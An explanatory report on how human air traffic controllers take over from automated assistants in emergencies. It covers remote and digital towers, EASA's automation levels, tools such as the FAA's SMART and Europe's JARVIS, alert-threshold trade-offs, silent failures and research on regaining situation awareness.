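# Handing air traffic control from an automated assistant to a human controller in an emergency, and the contingency procedures this requires

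## Control towers, remote towers and the three kinds of handover

Air traffic control is the ground service that prevents aircraft from colliding and keeps them moving in a sensible order. Controllers are licensed people who keep aircraft safely apart by issuing clearances and instructions. Software now does some of this work. An automated assistant is any program that handles traffic tasks a controller would otherwise do, whether by detecting, advising, deciding or acting. It may or may not use machine learning. If the assistant fails or meets a situation it cannot handle, a controller must take over while the traffic keeps moving, because airliners cannot stop in mid-air.

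A handover transfers responsibility for given traffic from one holder to another. The holder can be a person, an automated system or a whole facility. Handovers are routine and happen at every shift change, but they are harder when unplanned. They have also become more complicated over the last decade, because some controllers now work in front of screens in a room far from the airport, and a few handle more than one airport from the same seat.

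### The work in a tower

An airport controller is responsible for all traffic on the manoeuvring area (roughly, the runways and taxiways) and all aircraft flying near the airport. EASA's *Guidance Material on remote aerodrome air traffic services* (2023), the European Union safety agency's handbook on remote towers, repeats this legal definition of the traffic.

In a few ordinary minutes, a controller at a small airport with one runway may have to manage a student pilot, a turboprop and an inspection van. The student is flying the circuit, the rectangular path around the runway that ends in a landing. The turboprop, with forty people on board, is eight nautical miles out at 120 knots, so it will reach the runway in four minutes. The van is on the runway looking for debris. The controller calls the van off, hears the driver report clear, and looks to make sure. The controller then decides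 whether the student can land and get off the runway ahead of the turboprop or should fly a longer leg and follow it. The controller radios the decision to the student and must catch any mistake at once when the student repeats it back. Meanwhile, the approach controller, who handles flights in the wider area around the airport, telephones to ask when a waiting departure can go. The controller then gives the turboprop the wind and, once the runway is free, clearance to land.

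No single part of this is very hard, but the parts depend on each other, and much of what the controller knows isn't recorded in any system, such as that the student sounded nervous or that the van driver tends to be slow. Anyone who takes over two minutes in becomes responsible for the aircraft without knowing these things.

En-route controllers, who handle flights between airports, watch a surveillance display of one sector, a block of airspace, and don't see the aircraft themselves. They typically keep flights five nautical miles apart horizontally or a thousand feet apart vertically, and conflicts usually appear on the display some minutes ahead. Tower controllers rely on sight and look less far ahead, so applying a finding about en-route control to towers requires some argument.

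Many small airports have no controller, only a flight information officer. This service, called AFIS, gives pilots information and alerts the rescue services when needed. The officer can tell the turboprop's crew that a van is on the runway and a student is ahead of them, but cannot instruct either pilot. If an aircraft is in distress, the officer has to describe the situation and rely on the student to give way, whereas a controller could send the student away to clear the runway.

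### How a remote tower works

A controller in a conventional tower works at the airport and looks out through windows, while a controller in a remote tower watches a panorama of the runway and surrounding sky on screens, sent over data links from cameras on a mast at the airport. A separate camera that pans, tilts and zooms replaces binoculars. EASA also lists a remotely operated signalling lamp (useful when an aircraft's radio has failed), reproduction of the airfield's sound, voice communications, weather data, and controls for runway lights and navigation aids. Conventional towers have many of these too, but in a remote tower they also depend on the data links, so one broken link may disable some of them as well as the picture.

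How well the screens replace the window depends on what the controller has to make out. EASA distinguishes between detecting an object (something is there), recognising it (it is a light aircraft, or an animal) and identifying it (it is the particular aircraft that just called). Software helps with all three. Labels drawn from surveillance data can follow an aircraft across the picture, and image processing can frame anything that moves. The equipment at Bartow Executive Airport in Florida draws boxes round aircraft and has thermal cameras for darkness and fog (Airport Improvement, 2025). Even these boxes are a very modest kind of automated assistant, and a controller who has come to rely on them has to notice when one is missing.

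The screens can be anywhere from hundreds of metres to many kilometres from the airport. London City Airport's controllers work in Swanwick, about two hours away by road, according to Flying's *Coalition Pushes for Remote and Digital Air Traffic Control Towers*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now prefers the term "digital tower" because the room with the screens can also be at the airport itself, according to its *Digital Tower (DT) Systems*.

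A remote tower module is a workstation with screens, radio and controls, which EASA compares to the cab at the top of a conventional tower. A remote tower centre is a building that houses several modules and serves several airports. Sweden's centres in Sundsvall and Stockholm each have four modules, one per airport, and about 40 to 50 controllers, according to *Delivering air traffic services remotely* from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Union's research partnership for air traffic management. A centre may also have a supervisor and some spare modules. EASA says the number of spares depends partly on contingency needs.

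### One airport at a time, or several

Suppose one centre serves three quiet airports, A, B and C. In single mode, each airport has its own module and controller. If a pilot at A reports an engine fire, traffic at B and C continues as normal.

With sequential switching, one controller works A until the last morning departure has gone at 9:10, closes the service there, and opens B for an arrival at 9:40. The controller never handles two airports at once, so this is still single mode under EASA's definition. The risk comes from switching to an airport with a different runway direction, terrain and local habits. In 2019, IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, accepted sequential work under certain conditions but warned that controllers could become confused without enough time to adapt.

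In multiple mode, one person serves A and B at the same time from one module, so the engine fire at A occupies the only person watching B. The obvious remedy is splitting, or moving B to another module and another person. EASA likens this to the way en-route centres reallocate sectors, and says it depends on staff qualifications, module configuration and the traffic schedule. B can move only if someone qualified for B is free, at a module that can show B. Splitting is also a handover, and it happens when the person handing over B has the least time to explain the situation there.

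The case for multiple mode is mostly about money and staff. A controller at an airport with a few flights a day spends most of the shift waiting. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *The multiplier effect of SESAR remote towers* claims that one module can handle two airports with 15,000 to 40,000 movements a year, or three with fewer than 15,000, and that this arrangement needs up to 25% fewer controllers than single remote towers for the same traffic. IFATCA opposed simultaneous service outright. It worried that disorientation and simultaneous complications at two airports would impair a controller's reasoning and grasp of the traffic. It also feared radio congestion and pointed out that the tests so far had been only in simulators.

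The complaint about simulators is now dated, because Norway began a live trial in February 2026 in which one flight information officer serves two airports. The worry about simultaneous complications still applies. Fifteen thousand movements a year is about 41 a day, but a daily average is a poor guide to the workload in the ten minutes when airport A has a fire and airport B has a lost pilot.

### Remote towers in late 2026

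Japan has provided flight information from remote locations since 1974, at first with only a limited view of the airport. Sweden began operating the first full camera-based remote tower in 2015 according to EASA, or in 2014 according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking. The Norwegian remote tower centre at Bodø now serves 14 airports, with plans for 22.

Digital towers came later to the United States, where the FAA announced on 6 November 2026 that they were operating at Bartow and at Kenai Municipal Airport in Alaska. Ryan (2026), in *Digital Towers Operational at Two Airports*, dates the start at Bartow to September. That month the FAA gave its first system design approval, to the manufacturer Frequentis. The approval initially covers single-runway airports in Class D airspace, which surrounds many smaller airports with towers. Bartow and Kenai have the first towers under the new programme,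 but Leesburg in Virginia had a remote tower from 2018. The FAA judged it operationally viable in 2021 but ended the project in June 2023, after the developer, Saab, withdrew from the approval process. Leesburg's controllers moved into a temporary mobile tower.

Kenai has parallel runways and serves as a demonstration site. Alaska News' *Kenai airport is one of the first two in the US* (2026) describes FAA slides, shown to the local airport commission, in which the existing tower stays fully operational as a backup alongside the new system. A working tower with windows at the same airport is a very good fallback, but the next sites will not have one. AIN's *First Digital Towers in U.S. Now Online, More Approved* (2026) lists five more airports, in Florida, Maryland, North Carolina and Colorado, none of which has a tower today. Some are years off; a local aviation group at Venice, Florida,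 expects completion perhaps by mid-2028. Govly, a site that lists government tenders, describes an FAA request for up to 50 systems over five years.

*FAA Runs Tests while Winter Haven Preps for Remote Tower* (Lynch, 2025) reports that Winter Haven, one of the five, is to get its service from a control centre at Bartow. Serving two airports from one building need not mean multiple mode, since each can have its own controller, but a fire alarm at Bartow could interrupt service to both.

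Written guidance has lagged behind the equipment. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Guidance Material on Remote Aerodrome Air Traffic Services* (2026), a consolidated edition from January, includes nothing newer than the 2023 issue, so the European text predates the Norwegian trial. In the United States, Sanchez, Powell and colleagues (2026) drafted standards for masts, power supply and cabling in *Engineering Brief No. 112*, but expressly left out how to control traffic with this equipment. The FAA relies on its general air traffic orders for that.

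### Three emergencies and three handovers

The word "emergency" covers events with little in common. In the most familiar kind, an aircraft is in trouble, for example because an engine has failed, a passenger has collapsed or the pilot is lost in cloud. All the screens and radios in the tower still work, but the controller runs short of attention.

Equipment or automation can fail while every aircraft is working normally. The display may freeze, a radio frequency may go dead, or an automated assistant may stop or, worse, continue with wrong data. Staff can often keep a service going in degraded mode, with some functions lost and usually with less traffic. Losing a whole facility is different because its people and equipment become unavailable together. A fire, power failure or severed cable can force staff out of the building or cut off the information they need to control traffic.

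The three kinds of handover differ in who hands over control and who receives it. A handover from automation to a person requires a takeover, in which the controller has to notice that the assistant is no longer working adequately, understand the traffic and act. In a handover from person to person, one controller passes traffic to another, as at a shift change or when B splits from A. In a handover from facility to facility, control of the airport moves to another building. This may be a contingency tower, a standby facility that is often a remote tower. Budapest already had one in 2019, according to IFATCA's list.

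The same kind of emergency can call for different handovers, or for none. When an aircraft is in trouble, the controller should often keep that aircraft, because a new voice on the radio would delay the pilot, and hand all other traffic to a colleague, which is a handover from person to person. After an equipment failure, the handover depends on what broke. If the assistant fails, automation hands over to a person. If a module fails, there may be no handover at all, because the same controller can move to a spare module if there is one; otherwise a colleague with a working module takes over the airport. If the whole facility is lost, another facility takes over, and where no standby exists, neighbouring units have to look after the aircraft already in the air while the airport stops accepting more. Emergencies can also combine. An engine fire can disrupt the arrival order in a way that the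 designers of a sequencing assistant never tested, and the controller then has to take on the burning aircraft and the whole queue behind it in the same minute.

The three kinds of handover differ in how much the incoming controller can learn from the outgoing side. A colleague can mention a nervous student pilot or a slow van, but failed software leaves a log at best, and an evacuated building may leave nobody to ask. Controllers brief each other every day and facilities can rehearse an evacuation, so there is experience with handovers between people and between buildings. There is much less direct evidence about controllers taking over from automation in an actual emergency, and much of what can be said about it is inferred from the other two cases.

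The time budget for a handover depends on the traffic, no matter who hands over to whom. It runs from the first sign that a person is needed to the last moment when that person can still prevent harm. If sequencing software stops while the turboprop is eight miles out, the controller has less than four minutes, or less than one if the aircraft is two miles out.

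## What automated assistants do, and how they signal that a person must take over

When sequencing software fails with the turboprop eight miles out, the controller gets the full four minutes only if the failure is obvious. If the software keeps producing a plausible but wrong order of arrivals, most of that time may pass before anyone suspects a fault. The controller's workload also depends on what the software was doing. A missing label on a screen is a nuisance, but if the software was issuing instructions itself, the controller has to find out what each pilot last heard and continue from there.

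### EASA's levels of automation

EASA classifies AI in aviation by who makes decisions and who carries them out. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, describes three levels. Level 1 software assists a person who makes every decision and carries out every action. Level 2 software can select and carry out actions, but a person oversees all of them and can override the software at any time. Level 3 software has full authority, and the person monitors from a distance or takes no part. EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, also lists a Level 0 for background analysis with no link to decisions. The scale works for conventional programs too, because it doesn't depend on how the software reaches its results.

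The level largely determines what a controller loses when the assistant stops:

| Level | What the software does | What the controller loses if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses data in the background | Nothing at that moment |
| 1A, augmentation | Supplies information | Information |
| 1B, cognitive assistance | Suggests decisions and actions | Advice |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out a set share of the tasks under oversight | The action itself, for that share |
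| 2B, collaboration | Works towards a shared goal and can swap tasks with the controller | The action itself, and certainty about who was doing what |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts while a person monitors remotely | The action and the decisions behind it |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | Decides and acts alone | Everything, if a controller is available at all |

At Level 1A, software might label the turboprop with its speed and distance. If the label disappears, the controller can ask the pilot or look at another display. At Level 1B, the software might recommend that the student fly a longer leg and land second. Without that advice, the controller has to work out the landing order, which tower controllers do every day and which mostly takes extra attention. At Level 2, the software might send the instruction to the student itself. If it stops while doing so, the controller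 doesn't know whether the student received the instruction, and a wrong guess could put two aircraft on final approach together. At Level 3A, the controller may not have been following either aircraft and needs time to understand the traffic before acting effectively.

For a takeover, the step from Level 1 to Level 2 matters most. At Level 1 the controller has given every instruction personally and remembers at least some of them, and pilots are used to that controller's voice. The controller takes on no new responsibility when a Level 1 assistant fails, because the controller already had all of it. EASA holds that the person also remains accountable at Level 2, although the software has part of the authority. At both levels the controller must take over the software's work in the time the traffic allows, even if legal responsibility does not change.

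The levels are a poor guide to danger. A Level 1A tool that labels an aircraft with the wrong callsign could contribute to a collision, while a Level 2 program that dims the taxiway lights might do little harm. EASA therefore grades danger separately, through software assurance levels, of which level 1 is the strictest for air traffic systems. In Issue 02, EASA said it would at first accept no machine learning in items at the two strictest levels. It would accept unsupervised learning, in which the training data carry no labels, only at level 4. EASA cited limited operating experience and the lack of settled methods for showing that such software meets the most demanding objectives. Under that policy, the first machine-learning assistants to reach European controllers should be ones whose failure a controller can handle.

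The rules are still in draft. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, known as NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and a second one, due in 2026, is to add the framework to the regulations for each part of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. This draft extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations with no human user present, where a takeover would mean calling in someone who has not been watching.

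In its September paper, EASA warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants the person to have a workable role, with training, alerts, and means of override and recovery. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the role they expect a person to play is realistic in abnormal operations. An override button satisfies the definition of Level 2, but it helps only if the controller knows when to press it and what to do next.

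### The assistants of 2026

The most prominent new assistant is the FAA's SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). The FAA introduced it around Washington on 21 September 2026 and extended it to all 22 US en-route centres on 10 November. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict congestion. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and send scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which forwards them to individual facilities. Local managers decide whether to use the recommendations, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

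The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. On EASA's scale SMART would be a Level 1 system, since it supplies forecasts (1A) and recommendations (1B). If it stops, planners lose a forecast and some suggested routes, but every aircraft still has a controller. By 10 November it had helped to reroute only 180 flights in 50 days, fewer than four a day, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel.

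A bad forecast could still overload a controller. Suppose SMART underestimates the traffic heading for one sector because its staffing data are out of date, and managers accept a plan that sends ten extra flights there. An hour later, the sector's controller has too many aircraft. Nothing on the display shows that software contributed, so the controller would see the problem as ordinary heavy traffic. Turning SMART off would not remove any flights from the sector.

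Officials have consistently said that people will stay in charge. In April, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy answered "hell no" to the idea of AI replacing controllers, according to Travel Tomorrow. He also said that a controller would get a notice and could resolve a conflict an hour and a half or two hours ahead. The system the FAA introduced in September puts several people between the software and the controller. In June, FAA adviser Steve Fulton promised a "bounded introduction" limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above, according to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). A few days later, the FAA gave the contract to the startup Air Space Intelligence, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). The contract also covers new traffic-flow software for the command centre.

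The pace has drawn more criticism than the design. Ryan (2026) reports in *Duffy* that on 15 September Duffy said AI would be "a slow roll into the airspace", but SMART was nationwide eight weeks later. In October, more than two dozen lawmakers had asked the FAA to suspend the first rollout and explain its planned 90-day evaluation, but the expansion came on day 50. They also asked whether controllers could override a SMART recommendation after local managers had accepted it. This matters because a reroute that a manager has approved is harder to refuse than a suggestion from a program.

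On 13 November, three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led to a nationwide ground stop for departing flights. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor and pointed out that the platform doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) describes how the timing still drew attention to the system's safeguards. House Democrats had already asked for an audit, worried that the software might interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or invent safety-critical information. Twenty-four of them wrote again on 24 November to ask what data the FAA had used to validate SMART and what would keep air traffic control running in an outage. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) quotes their complaint that they had received no "substantive information" on validation.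 The FAA's answer about the ground stop is reassuring about sudden failure, because controllers would have no aircraft to take back from software with no live link to control. It doesn't show whether the specialists, managers and controllers along the chain would recognise a bad recommendation.

Europe's JARVIS project is closer to controllers' work, but it is still research. SESAR JU's *JARVIS* describes three assistants, for pilots, controllers and airport staff, and presents the controllers' version as a tool for tower operations. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists the functions of the controllers' assistant as resolving conflicts between aircraft, making tactical recommendations, correcting errors in flight plans and forecasting short-term traffic. All of these fit Level 1 as long as the controller issues the instructions.

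The tests so far have had little to do with towers. The French civil aviation university ENAC and Airbus Defence and Space collected data in a simulator from May to July 2024 to train the conflict-resolution software. The participants were qualified controllers and students who all knew en-route control, according to ENAC's *JARVIS (SESAR 3 Research Project)* (2024). The first real-time validation session, also in simulation, ran from 24 to 28 March 2025 (ENAC, 2025). Participants used a radar interface, according to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*. A good result would be encouraging for en-route centres but weaker evidence for towers, where a controller usually has less time to reject a bad suggestion.

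Two other European projects aim for higher levels of automation. EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-western Germany, has been developing ARGOS, software that works out instructions for en-route flights. ARGOS was meant to advise controllers first and later handle simple traffic itself, which would take it from Level 1B to at least Level 2. In Project Bluebird, the Alan Turing Institute, the British air traffic provider NATS and the University of Exeter have been training AI agents to control a sector in a simulated copy of UK airspace. Researchers can stop the simulation at any time, so an agent can safely run a whole sector without a person having to take over. A high score in the simulator is therefore no evidence about takeovers unless the trial hands traffic to a person partway through.

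Automation specific to remote towers mostly helps controllers see what is happening at the airport. The equipment at Bartow draws boxes around aircraft, which is Level 1A automation, and JARVIS's airport assistant is meant to detect intrusions. TRUSTY, another EU project, aims to make AI in remote towers understandable to its users, according to CORDIS's *Trustworthy AI gives remote digital towers a boost*. Some planned software would not require anyone to take over traffic if it crashed. Ryan (2026), in *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology*, reports that Midwest ATC, which runs more than 100 air traffic facilities, plans to use an AI model from Archer Aviation to search radio transcripts for investigations and training.

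SMART is therefore in operational use but does not control any aircraft, while JARVIS has been used in simulator sessions. With either system, the controller can in principle take over simply by no longer using its advice. A Level 2 assistant would need a handover procedure that tells the controller which instructions the assistant has sent, which ones the pilots have acknowledged and which aircraft are still waiting for an instruction.

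### Four ways a takeover begins

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish two jobs that people often treat as one. In what they call handover, a person takes over because the system has failed or reached its limits. In error detection, a person has to identify inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. Their framework covers AI in general, but the distinction fits air traffic control well. A controller has only to manage the handover if the assistant announces its limits, but must also detect errors if it doesn't.

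A takeover is most orderly when the assistant itself alerts the controller that conditions have moved outside those in which its makers tested it. EASA calls these conditions the operational domain for the whole system and the operational design domain for its machine-learning part, and expects applicants to define both. For a program that sequences arrivals, they might include a maximum wind, a maximum number of arrivals per hour and surveillance data no more than a few seconds old. The program compares each input with its limits. If the wind stays above its limit, the program withdraws its advice and displays an alert identifying the problem. The controller acknowledges the alert, checks which instructions are already in effect and sequences the traffic by hand.

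Such alerts tend to come late because a sensible designer doesn't want one for every gust. Suppose the program checks the wind once a minute and waits for three bad readings in a row before alerting. If the wind shifts just after a check, when the turboprop is eight miles from the runway, the third bad reading comes about three minutes later. The aircraft is then two miles out, and three of the four minutes available have passed, even though the program worked as designed. Checks on single inputs also miss new combinations of normal values. After an engine fire, for example, every aircraft's speed and height may be within normal limits although the combination is new to the program.

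A separate monitor can catch faults that the assistant cannot report, including its own crash. The simplest monitor expects a regular signal and sounds an alarm when the signal stops. It detects a stopped program within seconds but does not detect wrong answers. Other monitors check for data that have stopped updating, such as a frozen camera image, or calculate the same result by a different method and compare the two. Many control centres already have a more general monitor, the conflict alert, which warns when two aircraft are about to come too close, whatever the cause. However, it reacts only to the consequence of a fault, when most of the time to respond has gone.

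Comparing two predictions produces false alarms, since two methods seldom agree exactly. If the assistant predicts that the turboprop will arrive at 10:04:00 and the monitor predicts 10:04:40, a thirty-second tolerance triggers an alarm even though either time would have been safe. The controller must then work out which program is wrong. Widening the tolerance reduces the number of alarms but lets larger errors go undetected. If both programs use the same faulty surveillance feed, their predictions will agree and no alarm will sound. EASA is cautious about relying on such safeguards. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes justify a lower assurance level for one component by adding independent protection around it, but Issue 02 doesn't allow this for items inside the machine-learning part.

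A supervisor may order a takeover based on information that no single controller has. For example, two controllers at different modules might complain about the same odd advice, or a storm might be half an hour away. The supervisor can then have controllers resume the work while traffic is light, with an extra person beside them. Gaube and colleagues also describe a slower kind of oversight, in which developers check a system's results over days or weeks for declining performance. If they find it, a supervisor can withdraw the assistant before the morning shift, which is one of the easiest times for controllers to take over.

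A supervisor's order can also come late, because complaints take time to arrive, and it can cover more positions than necessary. If a fault affects one of six positions and the supervisor switches off the assistant at all six, six controllers have to take over at once, five of them needlessly. A small remote tower centre may have no supervisor on duty to give the order.

Finally, the controller can step in without any alert because the advice makes no sense or the traffic isn't doing what the screen predicts. This is the only trigger that depends entirely on the controller's attention, and it fails when the assistant's mistakes look plausible. EASA notes that people may also trust automated outputs too little, as well as too much. A controller who keeps rejecting good advice gets no benefit from the assistant but still has an extra display to read.

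With a Level 2 assistant, a controller who takes over only some of the aircraft can create a new problem. For example, the controller might turn the student away from the runway but leave the software in charge of the turboprop. The software might then speed up the turboprop to fill the gap the student left, while the controller is planning to use that gap for a departure. Each instruction is reasonable alone, but together they create a conflict. The controller needs a way to take over the whole runway sequence with one action, and a display that shows clearly whether the software is still sending instructions.

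### Setting the threshold for an alert

An assistant or its monitor usually has to raise an alert on incomplete evidence, so the designer chooses how much evidence is enough. A lower threshold catches more real problems but also interrupts controllers with more needless takeovers.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an assistant at one airport handles 10,000 traffic situations in a year, and 20 of them need a person to take over. The designer can choose among three settings, which produce needless alerts in 5%, 1% and 0.1% of the other 9,980.

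| Illustrative setting | Real problems caught | Real problems missed | Needless alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 19 | 1 | 499 | 4% |
| Middle | 16 | 4 | 100 | 14% |
| Strict | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The sensitive setting wrongly interrupts only one ordinary situation in twenty, but real problems are so rare that 499 of its 518 alerts are false. Half of the strict setting's alerts are real, which makes it look much more trustworthy to users, but it misses half the emergencies.

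The best setting depends on how bad a missed problem is compared with a needless takeover. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the sensitive setting causes 1 × 50 + 499 = 549 units of harm, the middle one 4 × 50 + 100 = 300 and the strict one 10 × 50 + 10 = 510, so the middle setting is best. If a miss is 200 times as bad, the totals are 699, 900 and 2,010, so the sensitive setting is best.

Let p be the probability that a person is needed, M the harm from a missed problem and F the harm from a needless takeover. An alert is worthwhile when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M). If M is 50 times F, the assistant should raise an alert whenever p exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If M is 200 times F, the threshold is about 0.5%. So when a missed problem does far more harm than a needless takeover, a well-designed assistant will raise many false alerts, and controllers may complain about them with good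 reason even if the designer set the threshold correctly.

Their complaints still matter, because the rule assumes that controllers respond equally well to every alert, and they may not after 499 false alarms in a year. Suppose they act in time on 95% of real alerts at the middle setting but on only 80% at the sensitive one. The middle setting then leads to 16 × 0.95 = 15.2 successful takeovers and the sensitive one to 19 × 0.80 = 15.2, so the sensitive setting adds 399 false alarms without adding any successful takeovers. Needless takeovers also carry risk. Each one gives a controller traffic that the assistant was handling well, and in multiple mode it draws the controller's attention away from the other airport.

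Waiting for more evidence also reduces false alarms, as in the example with the three wind readings, but it delays the takeover. A designer can reduce this trade-off by alerting the controller in two stages. At the first sign of trouble, the display marks the turboprop unobtrusively so that the controller starts following it. It signals for a takeover only when the evidence is stronger. The mark disrupts the controller's work far less than a takeover does, so its threshold can be much lower. This works only if the controller has attention to spare for the marks.

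People who get too many false alarms may also turn them off. In the 1990s, the FAA suppressed most warnings around Guam from a system that alerts controllers when an aircraft is dangerously low, because it produced so many nuisance alerts. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 flew into a hill on its approach to the airport, and 228 people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that mistakes by the crew caused the crash and listed the suppressed warnings among the contributing factors. A controller looking at the display that night would have seen no warning, just as when every aircraft is at a safe height.

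### When the assistant is wrong and nothing warns the controller

In a silent failure, an assistant keeps running and presents a wrong or incomplete result as if it were normal. It may leave out an aircraft, use old data or give a high-confidence result based on a wrong assumption. Changing the alert threshold often doesn't help, because the software calculates its uncertainty from the same bad information it uses for its advice.

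Suppose a sequencing assistant has recorded the turboprop's approach speed as 90 knots instead of 120. With the aircraft eight miles out, it predicts a landing in five minutes and twenty seconds instead of four minutes. The student needs four and a half minutes to finish the circuit, land and leave the runway, so the assistant recommends that the student go first, with an apparent margin of fifty seconds. The student will actually leave the runway thirty seconds after the turboprop is due to touch down. Ninety knots is an ordinary speed for a small aircraft, so no input is out of range. The program is running normally, and a monitor that reads the speed from the same flight data will not detect the error.

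The error can be detected after two minutes, though, when the turboprop is four miles out instead of the expected five. If the assistant updates the position but keeps the wrong speed, it now predicts a landing in two minutes and forty seconds, which is forty seconds earlier than it first forecast. A monitor that compared each forecast with the previous ones could raise an alert at that point. A controller could also spot the error, but only by remembering the earlier forecast or noticing that the aircraft is closing too fast. That would leave two minutes to send the student away from the runway or tell the turboprop to go around (break off the approach and climb).

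The level of automation affects how likely the controller is to catch a mistake in time. At Level 1B the assistant only recommends the order, so the controller can question it before either pilot hears it. At Level 2 the student may already have the instruction, and the controller has to notice the mistake and reverse it while the student is turning towards the runway. But a controller who has accepted a long run of good recommendations may approve the next one without checking it, in which case Level 1B offers little more protection than Level 2.

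Gaube and colleagues argue that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the person can spot them and how well the available interventions work. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so. A controller who has an override button but cannot see the assumed speed is close to that position, as is one who can see everything but learns of the error only when the turboprop is half a mile from the runway.

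Better explanations could help. EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, in the right detail and at the right time. Tower controllers don't have time for most kinds of explanation. With two minutes left, a controller can't read a paragraph on the assistant's reasoning, but one who knows the aircraft can check a single number. If the display showed "90 knots assumed" next to the turboprop's label, the controller could see the error before the student turned towards the runway.

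## How a controller regains the traffic picture, and how long it takes

A label reading "90 knots assumed" helps only a controller who knows where the student is and how small the gap to the turboprop will be. Controllers call this knowledge "the picture". The technical term is situation awareness, or knowing where the traffic is, what it means and what it will do next. Gaube and colleagues treat it as necessary for any safe handover from an AI system to a person.

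The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. A tower controller perceives a turboprop eight miles out and a student pilot halfway round the circuit, comprehends that the turboprop is much faster, and projects that both will need the runway at about the same time. According to *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), a Cranfield University study, losing awareness at any level delays hazard detection and weakens the response.

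After a takeover, the controller probably doesn't regain perception, comprehension and projection all at once. One look at the screen restores much of perception. Comprehension takes longer if the controller first has to find out what the assistant told the student to do. Projection depends on both, and on knowing how fast each aircraft is moving.

Researchers measure situation awareness in several ways. In the Cranfield experiment, the 18 participants rated their own awareness on a questionnaire. This method is quick, but it can't reveal what people don't know they missed. Other experimenters freeze the simulation and ask participants to recreate the traffic from memory, or leave it running and time their answers to short questions. A slow answer suggests that the person had to search for the information.

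### The out-of-the-loop problem

A person monitoring automation can lose the picture while looking straight at the screen, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. The classic account is psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. According to Xu's summary of it in *User Centered Design (VII)* (2022), operators intervene less and pay less attention as automation increases, which makes it harder for them to step in safely in an emergency. Designers automate partly because people make mistakes, but still rely on a person for the cases the automation can't handle, which are often the hardest.

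Bainbridge noticed that operators of manually controlled industrial plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A controller who takes over from a failed assistant doesn't get that time.

The habit of accepting advice that has usually been right contributes to the loss. People also tend to remember a landing order better if they worked it out themselves than if they only read it. Automation can remove feedback too. When the assistant sends an instruction by data link, the controller sees only an acknowledgement and misses the hesitation they would have heard in the student's spoken reply. Manual skills also fade over months without use.

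In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the idea by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules. After the program failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The participants' level of control mattered, and Xu reports that an intermediate level of automation could make up for the awareness lost under full automation. The experiment supports the mechanism, but because it used a navigation task, it can't be used to estimate how many seconds a controller needs to regain the traffic picture.

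Later research has mostly found the same. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 studies and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but reduced situation awareness and made people worse at taking over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder, and notes exceptions to it.

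### Experiments with air traffic

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a concept in which pilots share decisions with controllers. They gave the controllers a tool that helped them find conflicts between aircraft. When the tool was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they detected one particular conflict better without the tool than with it. The participants were fully qualified, so inexperience can't explain this result. But a single conflict in a simulator is weak evidence of how often controllers would miss one at work.

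Controllers may start to lose the traffic picture well before software acts on its own. General Aviation News (2009) describes an experiment with four groups. One group's display coloured aircraft by altitude, while the other groups had software that highlighted possible collisions, recommended ways to avoid them or resolved them automatically. When the simulation froze at random moments, participants recreated each aircraft's location, altitude, heading, destination and callsign from memory. The group with only coloured altitudes did far better than the other three, even though highlighting a possible collision is only Level 1A on EASA's scale. The test was hard on the more automated groups, though, because a controller who takes over can still read a callsign off the screen.

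Griffiths and colleagues tested how quickly people act by having 204 students at the University of Western Australia work three half-hour scenarios in a simplified en-route sector with a median of eight aircraft. For half the students, software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students decided whether to intervene. For the others, the software resolved conflicts itself by moving one aircraft up a thousand feet. In both groups, the software handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the other six without warning.

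The students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. In that time, an aircraft on final approach at 140 knots covers almost half a mile, and the distance between two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each shrinks by three miles. The two groups resolved about the same share of the missed conflicts, so the extra automation slowed the students but did not clearly cause more failures.

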